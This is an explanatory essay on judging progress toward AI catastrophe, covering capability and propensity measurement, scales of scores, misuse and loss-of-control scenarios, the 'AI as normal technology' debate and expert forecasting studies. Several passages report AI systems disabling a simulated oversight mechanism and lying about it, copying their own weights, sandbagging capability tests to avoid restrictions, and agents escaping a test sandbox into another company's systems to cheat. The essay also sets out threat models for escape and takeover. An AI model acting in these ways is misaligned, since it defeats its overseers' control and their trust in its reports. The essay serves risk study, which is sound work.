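# Measuring Progress Toward AI Catastrophe: Which Capabilities Count as Evidence

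## What it means to measure progress toward an AI catastrophe

Measuring progress toward an AI catastrophe means using real-world events and tests of AI systems to judge whether one is getting closer. AI safety researchers write catastrophic scenarios, in which AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. AI companies and governments test new models for the abilities these scenarios require. Much of the evidence consists of test scores, which have risen with successive models.

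No AI catastrophe has happened yet, which makes it hard to say how likely one is. Insurers can price fire policies because they have records of how often houses burn. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so any estimate of the danger is a judgement, and these judgements differ widely. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, reprints some of the estimates that Wikipedia collects for human extinction through loss of control over AI. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award for computer science, is listed at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton, who won the same award, at 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risk, at above 95%. The estimates do not all describe the same event. The 10–25% listed for Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, includes deliberate misuse.

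Mogensen and Stockton argue in *Beyond benchmarks* that if AI is about to transform society, leading indicators could give advance warning. Volcanologists also use early signs, but they know which ones to trust because they have watched the ground swell before past eruptions. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. The only basis for weighing a sign is therefore an argument about how a catastrophe would happen, and that argument needs as much checking as the measurements do.

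Most scenarios fall into two families. In the misuse family, people use an AI system to do harm they could not have done without it. For example, a small group asks a model to help it grow a lethal virus, the model troubleshoots each failed attempt, and the group releases the result. In the loss-of-control family, an AI system escapes human control. It might copy itself onto computers its developers cannot reach and go on pursuing aims that nobody gave it, while every attempt to shut it down fails. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same distinction and adds that misuse may be easier to evaluate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*), also covers other risks, such as damage to the labour market. These count as catastrophic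 scenarios only if they end in mass death or a lasting loss of control.

Measured ability has risen fast. METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. Amadori and colleagues report that METR found a rise from 30-second tasks in March 2023 to 15-minute tasks in February 2025. On METR's measure of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719, according to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Amadori and colleagues give no success rate for their figures, so the two pairs of figures can't be treated as one series. In computer security, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of task models can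 complete alone was doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### Ability, disposition and danger

A capability is what a system can do, while a disposition is what it tends to do when it can. For example, a locksmith can open the neighbours' front door but presumably has no tendency to. Researchers usually call a disposition a "propensity", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the contrast in much the same words.

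The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat a capability as a hidden property that predicts success across tasks, and they start from a formula long familiar in educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half, and more ability always raises it. For a disposition, they replace the single difficulty b with a lower and an upper limit, because too much or too little of a tendency can spoil a result. One of their examples offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5.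 A timid system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, and both do worse on average than a system between them that takes the 50% chance of $30.

We also cannot infer a system's disposition from its capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of risky tendencies in areas such as biology and computer security, found that general ability and safety were largely unrelated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top for ability but had one of the worst safety results, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly ranked for ability, was much safer. Newer models have replaced both, and one comparison cannot show that ability and safety will stay unrelated.

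The distinction matters differently for misuse and for loss of control. A person who misuses a model supplies the harmful intention, so the model needs only the ability and a willingness to comply. A system that escapes control has to act against its operators' wishes, either because it has aims of its own or because it pursues a task too eagerly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the incident as an example of dangerous ability combined with unwanted behaviour.

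A capability test can also miss abilities that a model has. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because it had the wrong instructions, too few tools or too little time. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the system can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which calls for tests of both capability and propensity, states that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful ability.

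A test's scores can serve as a capability axis, which is a measurable ability used to compare systems over time. One such axis is the length of task that a model can complete. Another is a capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. A danger threshold is the level on an axis at which a scenario becomes possible.

In CSIS's account, an actor reaches the threshold by accumulating resources. Every actor starts with some, such as money, training, a laboratory or a network of helpers, and AI adds others. The same model can therefore bring a state laboratory past the threshold and leave a novice far below it, so a threshold means little unless it specifies the actor and the harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) made an early attempt to define thresholds with a list of "tripwire" capabilities. A threat qualified if, without safeguards, it had a real chance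 of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. These criteria set how severe the harm must be, but not yet the score at which a model could cause it.

An indicator is an observable event or measurement that should change one's estimate of how likely a scenario is. Test scores can be indicators, and so can events outside any test. For example, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whose views Mogensen and Stockton summarise, would like to know what share of code changes inside AI companies were both written and reviewed by AI systems. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* warns that one skill may be a poor stand-in for another in a model, even if people who have one usually have both. Someone who passes a law exam can usually also keep track of a filing deadline, but a model that passes may not.

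That warning is a special case of a wider problem, construct validity, which is how far a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A test of "reasoning", for example, uses a set of questions to estimate an abstract ability, and people who rely on the score care about the ability itself. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. The designers defined what they meant to measure in 78.2% of cases, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. The other benchmarks may still be valid, but a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures.

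### What kind of number a score is

Even if a test measures the right ability, its scores may support fewer claims than they seem to. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of measurement scales in 1946, and three of his scales matter here.

| Scale | Everyday example | What the numbers support | The matching claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Order | Model B is better than model A |
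| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Order and the size of gaps | Models improved more this year than last |
| Ratio | Metres | Order, gaps and multiples | Model B is twice as capable as model A |

First and second place in a race might be a hundredth of a second apart, or a minute. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the point where water freezes. Four metres is twice as long as two metres because zero metres means no length at all.

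The version of Stevens's table printed in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores as ordinal, alongside the hardness of minerals. A score of 60 is 20 marks higher than a score of 40, but marks are not units of ability. The essay on the y-axis gives the example of a mathematics test on which one person gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4. The first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better. When a score is only loosely linked to an ability, it can still rank people by that ability, but the gap between two scores doesn't show how much the people differ. Some measures are tightly linked to the ability. Someone who takes twice as long as a professional to sprint 100 metres is about half as fast, because the ability in question is running speed itself.

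The choice of scale can move a forecast by a year or more. Suppose the best model scores 20%, 40% and 60% on an invented test in three successive years, and the danger threshold is 95%. A straight line through the percentages reaches the threshold in another year and nine months. The formula above instead uses log-odds, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. On that scale, the same scores are −1.39, −0.41 and 0.41, the threshold is 2.94, and a line at the average yearly gain takes nearly three years to reach it. Both scales put the models in the same order, and the scores alone give no reason to prefer either.

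### The argument in five premises

People often go from a rising chart to an approaching catastrophe in a single step. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The scenario requires certain abilities.
2. A given test measures one of them.
3. Scores on that test are rising at a known rate.
4. The rise will continue to the level required.
5. Nothing else the scenario needs will be missing.

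If all five hold, the scenario becomes possible around when the scores reach that level, though that does not mean anyone will carry it out.

Suppose a test consists of written questions about growing viruses, and someone concludes from its scores that within two years an amateur with a chatbot could start a pandemic. The first premise of this argument is that the scenario requires such knowledge, and the argument fails if it doesn't, for example because the amateur could buy a finished sample. CSIS applies a similar standard, under which a skill is dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on causing harm.

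It fails on the second if the questions reward something other than knowledge of viruses, such as general skill at eliminating wrong answers. For example, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Developers report one of the accuracy scores as a measure of social bias, but its ranking of the models was closer to those from the reasoning tests than to those from the other bias tests.

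The rate in the third premise may be less certain than it looks. Cotra points out that companies choose when to publish scores, so the best public model may lag behind the best model in existence. A published rate also depends on the years it covers. Amadori and colleagues quote a doubling time of seven months for METR's task lengths, but they also cite a rise from 30 seconds to 15 minutes in 23 months, which implies a doubling time of under five months. The most likely reason for the difference is that the seven-month figure is an average over a longer run of models.

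The fourth premise fails if scores stall at 70% because the remaining questions require laboratory skills that nobody has written down. The fifth fails if the amateur has all the necessary knowledge but no laboratory, materials or practical experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes considerable uncertainty about how much AI raises the real risk from biological and chemical weapons, given the practical barriers to making them, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In a scenario where AI escapes control, the fifth premise also requires that the system tend to act against its operators and that their safeguards fail.

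Because the conclusion needs every premise, moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33%. That figure is the probability that all the premises are true, not the probability of a catastrophe. If a premise fails, there is one less reason to expect a catastrophe by a certain date, but it might still happen by another route, such as an amateur buying a finished sample instead of making one. It might also happen sooner if the test understated what models could do.

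The premises also help show where experts disagree. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement" camp, which expects AI to take over many human tasks without catastrophe and typically expects slower progress. Its members mostly doubt that AI capabilities will rise to the level a catastrophe requires. A "dominance" camp expects superhuman AI within years, as the "extinction" camp does, but trusts its operators to keep it under control, so it denies that the last ingredient of an escape will be present. Another year of rising scores should worry the replacement camp, but it would do little to resolve the disagreement between the other two, which already expect scores to rise.

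## What an AI catastrophe would require

What a catastrophe requires depends on how it is defined. It takes less to kill a million people than to kill everyone, and less to seize one company than every government. Without a defined outcome, nobody can check the first of the five premises, that the scenario requires certain abilities, or the last, that everything else it requires will be present.

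### Defining the outcome

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, has used a strict definition. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) asked experts and forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate (roughly, direct) cause. A plague that killed half of humanity would not count, even if an AI system had designed it.

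Estimates of the risk depend on how catastrophe is defined. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked participants about "existential catastrophe", which meant either extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. They also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median sceptic about AI risk gave existential catastrophe a probability of 0.12% and the mass deaths 1%, about eight times as much. The median among participants worried about AI was 32% for the mass deaths, so the two groups still differed widely.

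None of these outcomes includes a takeover that most people survive. AI systems could gain control of governments and resources while the economy grew and the population held steady. Some people fear this more than mass death. The FRI researchers tried to write a question about it and ended up asking about the "displacement" of humans by AI. But the wording also covered a world in which people willingly defer to AI advisers, and left unclear whether a merger of people with AI would count.

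Suppose a government follows its AI adviser on every budget for twenty years. It may do so because the advice is good, or because it can no longer run the country without the adviser. The budgets would be the same in both cases. The difference is whether the government could go back to deciding them itself, and nobody would know that until it tried. When participants were asked about displacement, the median worried participant expected it by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450. Since the question covers both welcome and unwelcome outcomes, the gap shows that the two groups expect very different futures, but not how much they disagree about danger.

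*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines a loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A researcher interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses the phrase more broadly, for a gradual erosion of human oversight that has already begun. Examples include models that deceive their evaluators or alter code to avoid a shutdown. The broad sense helps people notice early signs, but it covers both a model misbehaving in a laboratory and a permanent loss of self-government, and only the second belongs in the same class as mass death.

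### Working backwards from the outcome

Once the outcome is specified, one can work backwards and ask what must have happened before each step. In one misuse scenario, a small group uses a model to help make and release a lethal virus. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes existing tests for this kind of help.

| Step | What the group needs | Tests of AI help |
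|---|---|---|
| Learn what to do | Specialist knowledge | Many benchmarks made of questions |
| Do the laboratory work | Practical skill, and a way to fix failed attempts | Troubleshooting tests, and a few studies of people doing harmless substitute tasks |
| Obtain materials and equipment | Money, suppliers and regulated goods | Little beyond substitute tasks |
| Cause mass death | A disease that spreads despite the public response | None that Bengio and colleagues describe |

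Most of the tests measure knowledge, because questions are easy to ask and mark. Researchers often test how much AI helps with harmless procedures similar to weapons work, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because research on real weapons work could break treaties or spread dangerous information. Most evaluations cover one tool at a time, although a real group could combine several. For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether the tests overstate or understate the risk.

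Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps trained virologists work faster or helps novices, who need help with every step. If it mainly helps virologists, a rising score on a knowledge test matters less than it seems to, because they already have the knowledge it covers.

For several years, researchers have been listing the abilities a system would need to escape its developers' control. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, persuasion, long-horizon planning, situational awareness and self-proliferation, the ability of a system to spread copies of itself. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave a similar list for loss of control, which they call incomplete.

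| Step | Ability | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a test | Situational awareness, or using information about itself and its setting | Yes |
| Hide what it is doing | Deception and evasion of oversight | Yes, in simulated settings |
| Win people's help | Persuasion, and predicting people's beliefs and motives | Yes, some with little at stake |
| Copy itself elsewhere | Autonomous replication | Yes, for separate parts of the task |
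| Work unaided for a long time | Long-term planning | Yes, tests of task length |
| Defeat attempts to regain control | Cyber attack and self-defence | General cyber tests and a few laboratory demonstrations |
| Cause mass death, or make the loss of control last | Depends on the scenario | No single test |

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems had shown only rudimentary forms of these abilities, mostly in laboratories. One model, told to reach its goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. In at least one study, a model copied weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server after researchers presented them as its own. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use before renting out computers.

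The scenario also requires a system to combine these abilities in the right order, over a long period and in the real world. A high score in one row of the table is weak evidence that a system can do this. Bengio and colleagues judged that systems of the time could not. The Singapore document repeated the judgement in August 2026, but it cites the International AI Safety Report for it, so it adds no independent evidence.

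A system with every ability in the table would still need a disposition to act against its operators, or a person to direct it. Bengio and colleagues mention that such a person might be motivated by malice or by the belief that humans ought to have less control over AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats deliberate release as a separate way to lose control. Deliberate release requires no unwanted tendency in the system, so a model could pass every test of disposition and still be dangerous if someone wanted to release it.

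The harm also depends on where the system runs. Bengio and colleagues describe three features of its surroundings. Criticality is the importance of whatever the system works with, such as a power grid. Access means the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions it is authorized to take, such as making payments. A customer-service chatbot and a system that manages cloud computers might run on the same model and get the same test scores, but only the second has an obvious opportunity to copy itself.

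### The objection that capability is not power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a general objection on such facts about deployment. They expect AI to resemble electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" replaces intelligence with power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but technology has given them the power to alter the planet's climate. On this view, ranking minds by intelligence does not show what any of them can do to the world.

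Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. This would lead to a loss of control only if greater capability gave AI systems greater power and those systems then acted against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that sufficiently capable systems will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting systems to act as their developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think that preventing capable systems from gaining power is more promising.

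Their main reason is that organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. They imagine an owner who tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and have it redesigned, so it would never reach a position where the same fault could cause a catastrophe.

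Organisations can also limit a system they trust by giving it only the access its task requires, keeping its actions reversible, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-outs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage this, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They point out that among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise and Uber had worse safety practices and lost their place in the market. But this evidence comes from a handful of companies in an industry where crashes are visible and easy to trace to a company. Their own counterexample is social media, where harms are much harder to trace to a product and competition did little to make companies careful.

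The evidence that important uses of AI spread slowly is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 applications used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety explains much of the delay. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

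Ordinary uses of AI take time as well. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. More recently, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but that reported use in the United States ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

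Such figures suit a forecast about jobs, which depends on how much work AI does across the whole economy. They are less useful for forecasting catastrophe, because one system in charge of one critical network might be enough to cause it and would hardly change the national average. A more useful measure for that forecast is the greatest authority that anyone in the world has given to an AI system.

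### Replies to the objection

AI companies can use a new model internally before the rest of the economy adopts it. Mogensen and Stockton cite *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading company sells products only slightly better than its rivals' and keeps its best models secret. If these models were speeding up the company's own research, surveys of other firms would show nothing unusual. A company that gives a model real authority over its research has deployed it, so internal use can be risky even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor hold, risk comes mainly from deployment rather than development.

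A system may also gain access that nobody granted. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026. Their capabilities gave them the access directly, without any organisation deciding to trust them with more. An organisation that relies on limited permissions is therefore relying on the system not being capable of getting around them.

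The paperclip robot's fault shows up early, but a more capable system's might not. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. A system that behaved well only when observed could get through all the minor jobs and be given an important one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Current evidence partly supports them, because models that deceive in experiments usually fail in basic ways or get caught. But that evidence comes from models researchers have caught, so it is a weaker guide to any they have missed.

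Adoption can itself be dangerous. Amadori and colleagues describe how people could come to rely on AI so heavily that they become unwilling or unable to switch it off. Competition makes this more likely, especially between armies, because a commander may fear losing to an enemy whose AI makes decisions faster. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument about cautious organisations does not cover armies, which are under the greatest pressure to hurry. The slow pace of adoption would delay this dependence, though any further adoption would still bring it closer.

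Some critics of *AI as Normal Technology* accept that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts this but denies that it makes AI continuous with past technologies, since the eventual outcome could still be unusual.

The most recent exchange began in May 2026 with *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology* (which has the same name as their essay), Thompson agreed with them about jobs: economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. He disagreed about safety because he thought that AI develops dangerous abilities even its makers do not foresee, and that this could justify governments stopping companies from selling some products.

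In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan separated two arguments that readers had often confused. Slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs, but an attacker does not need to wait for any organisation to adopt it. Their argument about misuse relies instead on the balance between attack and defence and on society's ability to absorb an attack. They also argued that restrictions on AI would not fully contain it. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. The reply narrows their objection, because in the virus scenario the barriers are materials, laboratory skill and public health, and firms' reluctance to adopt AI offers no protection.

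The summer's incidents then shifted the argument to loss of control. Many AI safety researchers saw them as alignment failures, while security practitioners mostly blamed companies for skipping basic precautions. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* traces this split to an old disagreement over whether to give systems the right goals or contain them from outside.

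In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan took a position between the two in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They hold that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. But they describe the control of AI agents as an unsolved problem that will get harder as the agents improve. They want more research, better tools, and changes inside companies so that developers use those tools. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can then keep pace with capability.

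Their 2025 essay relied mainly on market forces to keep people in charge. In their newer position, safety depends on whether control keeps up with capability, which is closer to their critics' view. The two sides still disagree about whether it is likely to. A chart of capability can't settle that disagreement, however steeply it rises, because it doesn't measure control.

### Adoption and permissions as indicators

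If a catastrophe requires power as well as capability, the indicators should include measures of power. Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate of new AI applications a key metric, and they would measure it by hours of use rather than the number of users. They would also separate uses with serious consequences from trivial ones. For example, a chatbot has more power when one bank lets it approve loans than when a million people ask it for recipes.

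According to Mogensen and Stockton, Ajeya Cotra would look at how much high-level decision-making AI companies actually hand to AI. Companies may not want to reveal this. She considers having an outside body publish one combined figure for the industry, but doubts it would hide much, because there are so few companies that people could guess their individual figures. She is also sceptical of confidential reports to a government agency, since a small agency with few technical staff might not interpret them in time.

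Permissions are easier to record. A company can list which of its systems may run code, spend money, open accounts or create new computing resources, and how many of those actions need a person's approval. But the July incident showed that systems can reach more than the company has allowed, so a useful record would also include every case in which a system gained access outside its permissions, even if it did no damage.

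McCaslin and colleagues defined the loss of power in terms of events that forecasters can count. Their "administrative disempowerment warning shot" would occur if, by 2030, AI systems in some country did any of several things on a large scale, such as freezing assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. These thresholds are clear, but the published summary does not distinguish a system that acts on its own from one that carries out a government's orders. The events would also come late, because people should have been able to see the danger from earlier indicators.

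### What one rising ability does to the odds

The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two sceptics who claim no expertise in AI, calls for closer scrutiny of the pathways to catastrophe and the mathematics behind risk estimates. An invented example shows how much the mathematics can matter. Suppose a loss of control requires four conditions, and someone gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

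| Condition | Starting estimate | Only ability improves | Ability also brings access and evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is able to do it | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| It tends to act against its operators | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| It has or gains enough access | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The operators fail to stop it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **All four** | **1.2%** | **2.4%** | **9.5%** |

Multiplying the starting estimates gives 1.2%. If tests show that the system almost certainly has the ability, the first estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and the result doubles to 2.4%. Better test scores cannot raise the result above 20%, the smallest of the other three estimates, because a product of probabilities is never larger than any one of them.

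The last column shows what happens if the ability also affects other conditions. A system that is better at hacking may obtain access nobody gave it, and one that is better at deception may be harder to stop. Doubling those two estimates brings the result to about eight times the starting figure. Much of the dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics is about which column is closer to the truth. Both columns stay under the same 20% ceiling, which only evidence about the system's disposition could change.

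A long list of conditions can also make a catastrophe seem less likely than it is. Ten conditions at 0.8 each give a product of 11%, but the later ones may be almost certain once the first few hold. For example, a system that has already escaped, copied itself and hidden the copies will probably manage to stay running. Someone who assigns 0.8 to every later step anyway will get a low estimate because they divided the scenario into many steps.

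A catastrophe can also happen in more than one way. Amadori and colleagues describe escape, reliance and manipulation, and deliberate release and misuse make five. For independent routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose all five routes need the same AI ability and that, once it exists, each has a 2.4% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.976⁵, or 11.4%. If the ability has a 50% chance of existing, the overall risk is 5.7%. If that chance rises to 99%, the risk rises to 11.3%. The risk nearly doubles, as it did for a single route, but it now increases by more than five percentage points instead of about one. The least likely condition on any one route also no longer limits the total, because the other routes may not need it.

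The total depends on how separate the routes are. If all five would succeed only through the same company's poor security, the total falls towards that of a single route. If there is a route that nobody has thought of, leaving it off the list makes the total too low.

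## Which events would change experts' minds

One way to find good indicators is to ask well-informed people which events would change their estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute did this between May 2022 and October 2023 in its *Conditional Trees* study (McCaslin et al., August 2024). The detailed ratings come from only 19 people, and the researchers use them to demonstrate a method, so they are weak evidence of what experts in general believe. But they show how two people can expect the same advance in AI and disagree about what it would mean.

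### From interviews to questions

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a strong record of accuracy on short-term questions. In interviews of about an hour, each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (a world population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named an event that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and that would greatly raise their estimate. After saying what their estimate would be if it happened, they went on to events for about 2050 and 2070. This produced a "conditional tree", a chain of events in which each one changes the probability of what follows. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

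Few of these ideas were precise enough to forecast. One expert imagined AI leaving many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some area of administration, followed by an inadequate response. The research team turned this into the question about administrative disempowerment, which is based on countable events such as frozen assets and blocked votes. But the team left the inadequate response out of the final question. A country could meet the criteria and then deal with the problem well, which might have reassured the expert.

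The interviews produced 75 questions, too many to rate carefully. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and five people who knew the worried experts' views picked the questions they thought those experts would value. The researchers relied mostly on these quick judgements to choose 13 of the 75 for a detailed rating, and added some popular questions from forecasting websites. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts, who had less time, each rated a random selection of three or six, so each question they saw has only four to six expert ratings.

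On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. The gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the experts, from a list of people recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, the median expert put the chance at 3%. Because all the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, we can't tell from the study whether a difference in their ratings comes from professional knowledge, forecasting skill or the opinions they already held.

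### How to score a question

A question about a future event is useful to a forecaster if the event has a real chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot. News that AI had killed half of humanity would change anyone's estimate, but almost nobody expects that by 2030. A more likely event may not change a forecaster's estimate at all. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data files, a forecaster called Eve gives AI doom a 3% chance. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but such an attack wouldn't change her 3% estimate, so the question has no value to her.

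The value of information combines the two considerations. It is the change in belief that a forecaster expects from learning the answer, averaged over the possible answers. If U is extinction by 2100 and c is the event, then:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

P(U|c) is the estimate of extinction if the event happens, and D measures how far a new estimate q is from an old estimate p:

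D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the estimate does not change. Because it uses logarithms, it heavily weights changes in small probabilities. A move from 0.1% to 10% counts about 18 times as much as a move from 40% to 50%, although each adds about ten percentage points.

The most valuable answer possible would come from an oracle that knew whether AI will cause extinction. Its value equals the entropy of the forecaster's current estimate, a measure of uncertainty that is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%:

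H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

McCaslin and colleagues divide the value of information by this maximum. A score of 100% means the answer would remove all the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction, and 0% means it would remove none. Without the division, every question would score near zero for a forecaster who put the chance of extinction at one in a million, because they have so little uncertainty to remove.

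One superforecaster's answers show how the score works. This person put extinction at 0.1% and gave "administrative disempowerment", the question about frozen assets and similar restrictions, a 0.5% chance of happening by 2030. If it happened, their estimate of extinction would rise to 10%. The survey did not need to ask what they would think if it didn't happen, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by their chances:

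0.1% = (0.5% × 10%) + (99.5% × x)

The first term on the right is 0.05%, so x is 0.05% divided by 0.995, or about 0.05%. Half of this forecaster's estimate of the risk therefore depends on that one event, and the estimate should fall by about half if the event hasn't happened by 2030.

| Outcome | Its chance | New estimate | D from 0.1% | Chance × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.005 | 10% | 0.3666 | 0.00183 |
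| It does not happen | 0.995 | 0.05% | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| **Expected value** | | | | **0.00198** |

The entropy of a 0.1% estimate is 0.00791. Dividing 0.00198 by 0.00791 gives 25%, the score McCaslin and colleagues report for this forecaster. More than nine tenths of that score comes from an outcome the forecaster gives a 1 in 200 chance, so they will most likely learn much less from the question than the score suggests.

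The other seven superforecasters gave the event an average chance of 18%, and on average it would hardly have changed their estimates. Three of them would not have changed their estimate at all, and one would have lowered it. The average score of all eight was 3.55%, which means that the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. The researchers kept the extreme answer because, in such a small sample, one unusual person may represent many others who think the same way. They also compared each rating with the same person's other ratings, which reduces the effect of people who give high scores to everything. On that measure, the superforecasters' top question for 2030 was about engineered pathogens.

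The same arithmetic limits how far a likely event can raise a sceptic's estimate. The estimate after an event can't be higher than today's estimate divided by the event's probability. Someone who puts extinction at 0.1% and the event at 18% can therefore go no higher than 0.56% if the event happens. Forecasters often broke this rule at first, and the survey software prompted them to revise their answers. The mistake is easy to make, which is a reason to be careful with any estimate of what someone would think if an event happened.

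### What the questions asked

The short titles of the questions leave out a lot. These are the conditions for a "yes" on the main ones.

| Question | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | In one country, AI systems do at least one of the following: cut off 1% of the population from their assets, or freeze assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year; keep 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election in a liberal democracy; restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months; restrict internet access for more than 10% for three months; legally bar more than 5% of citizens from some kind of housing or job for a year |
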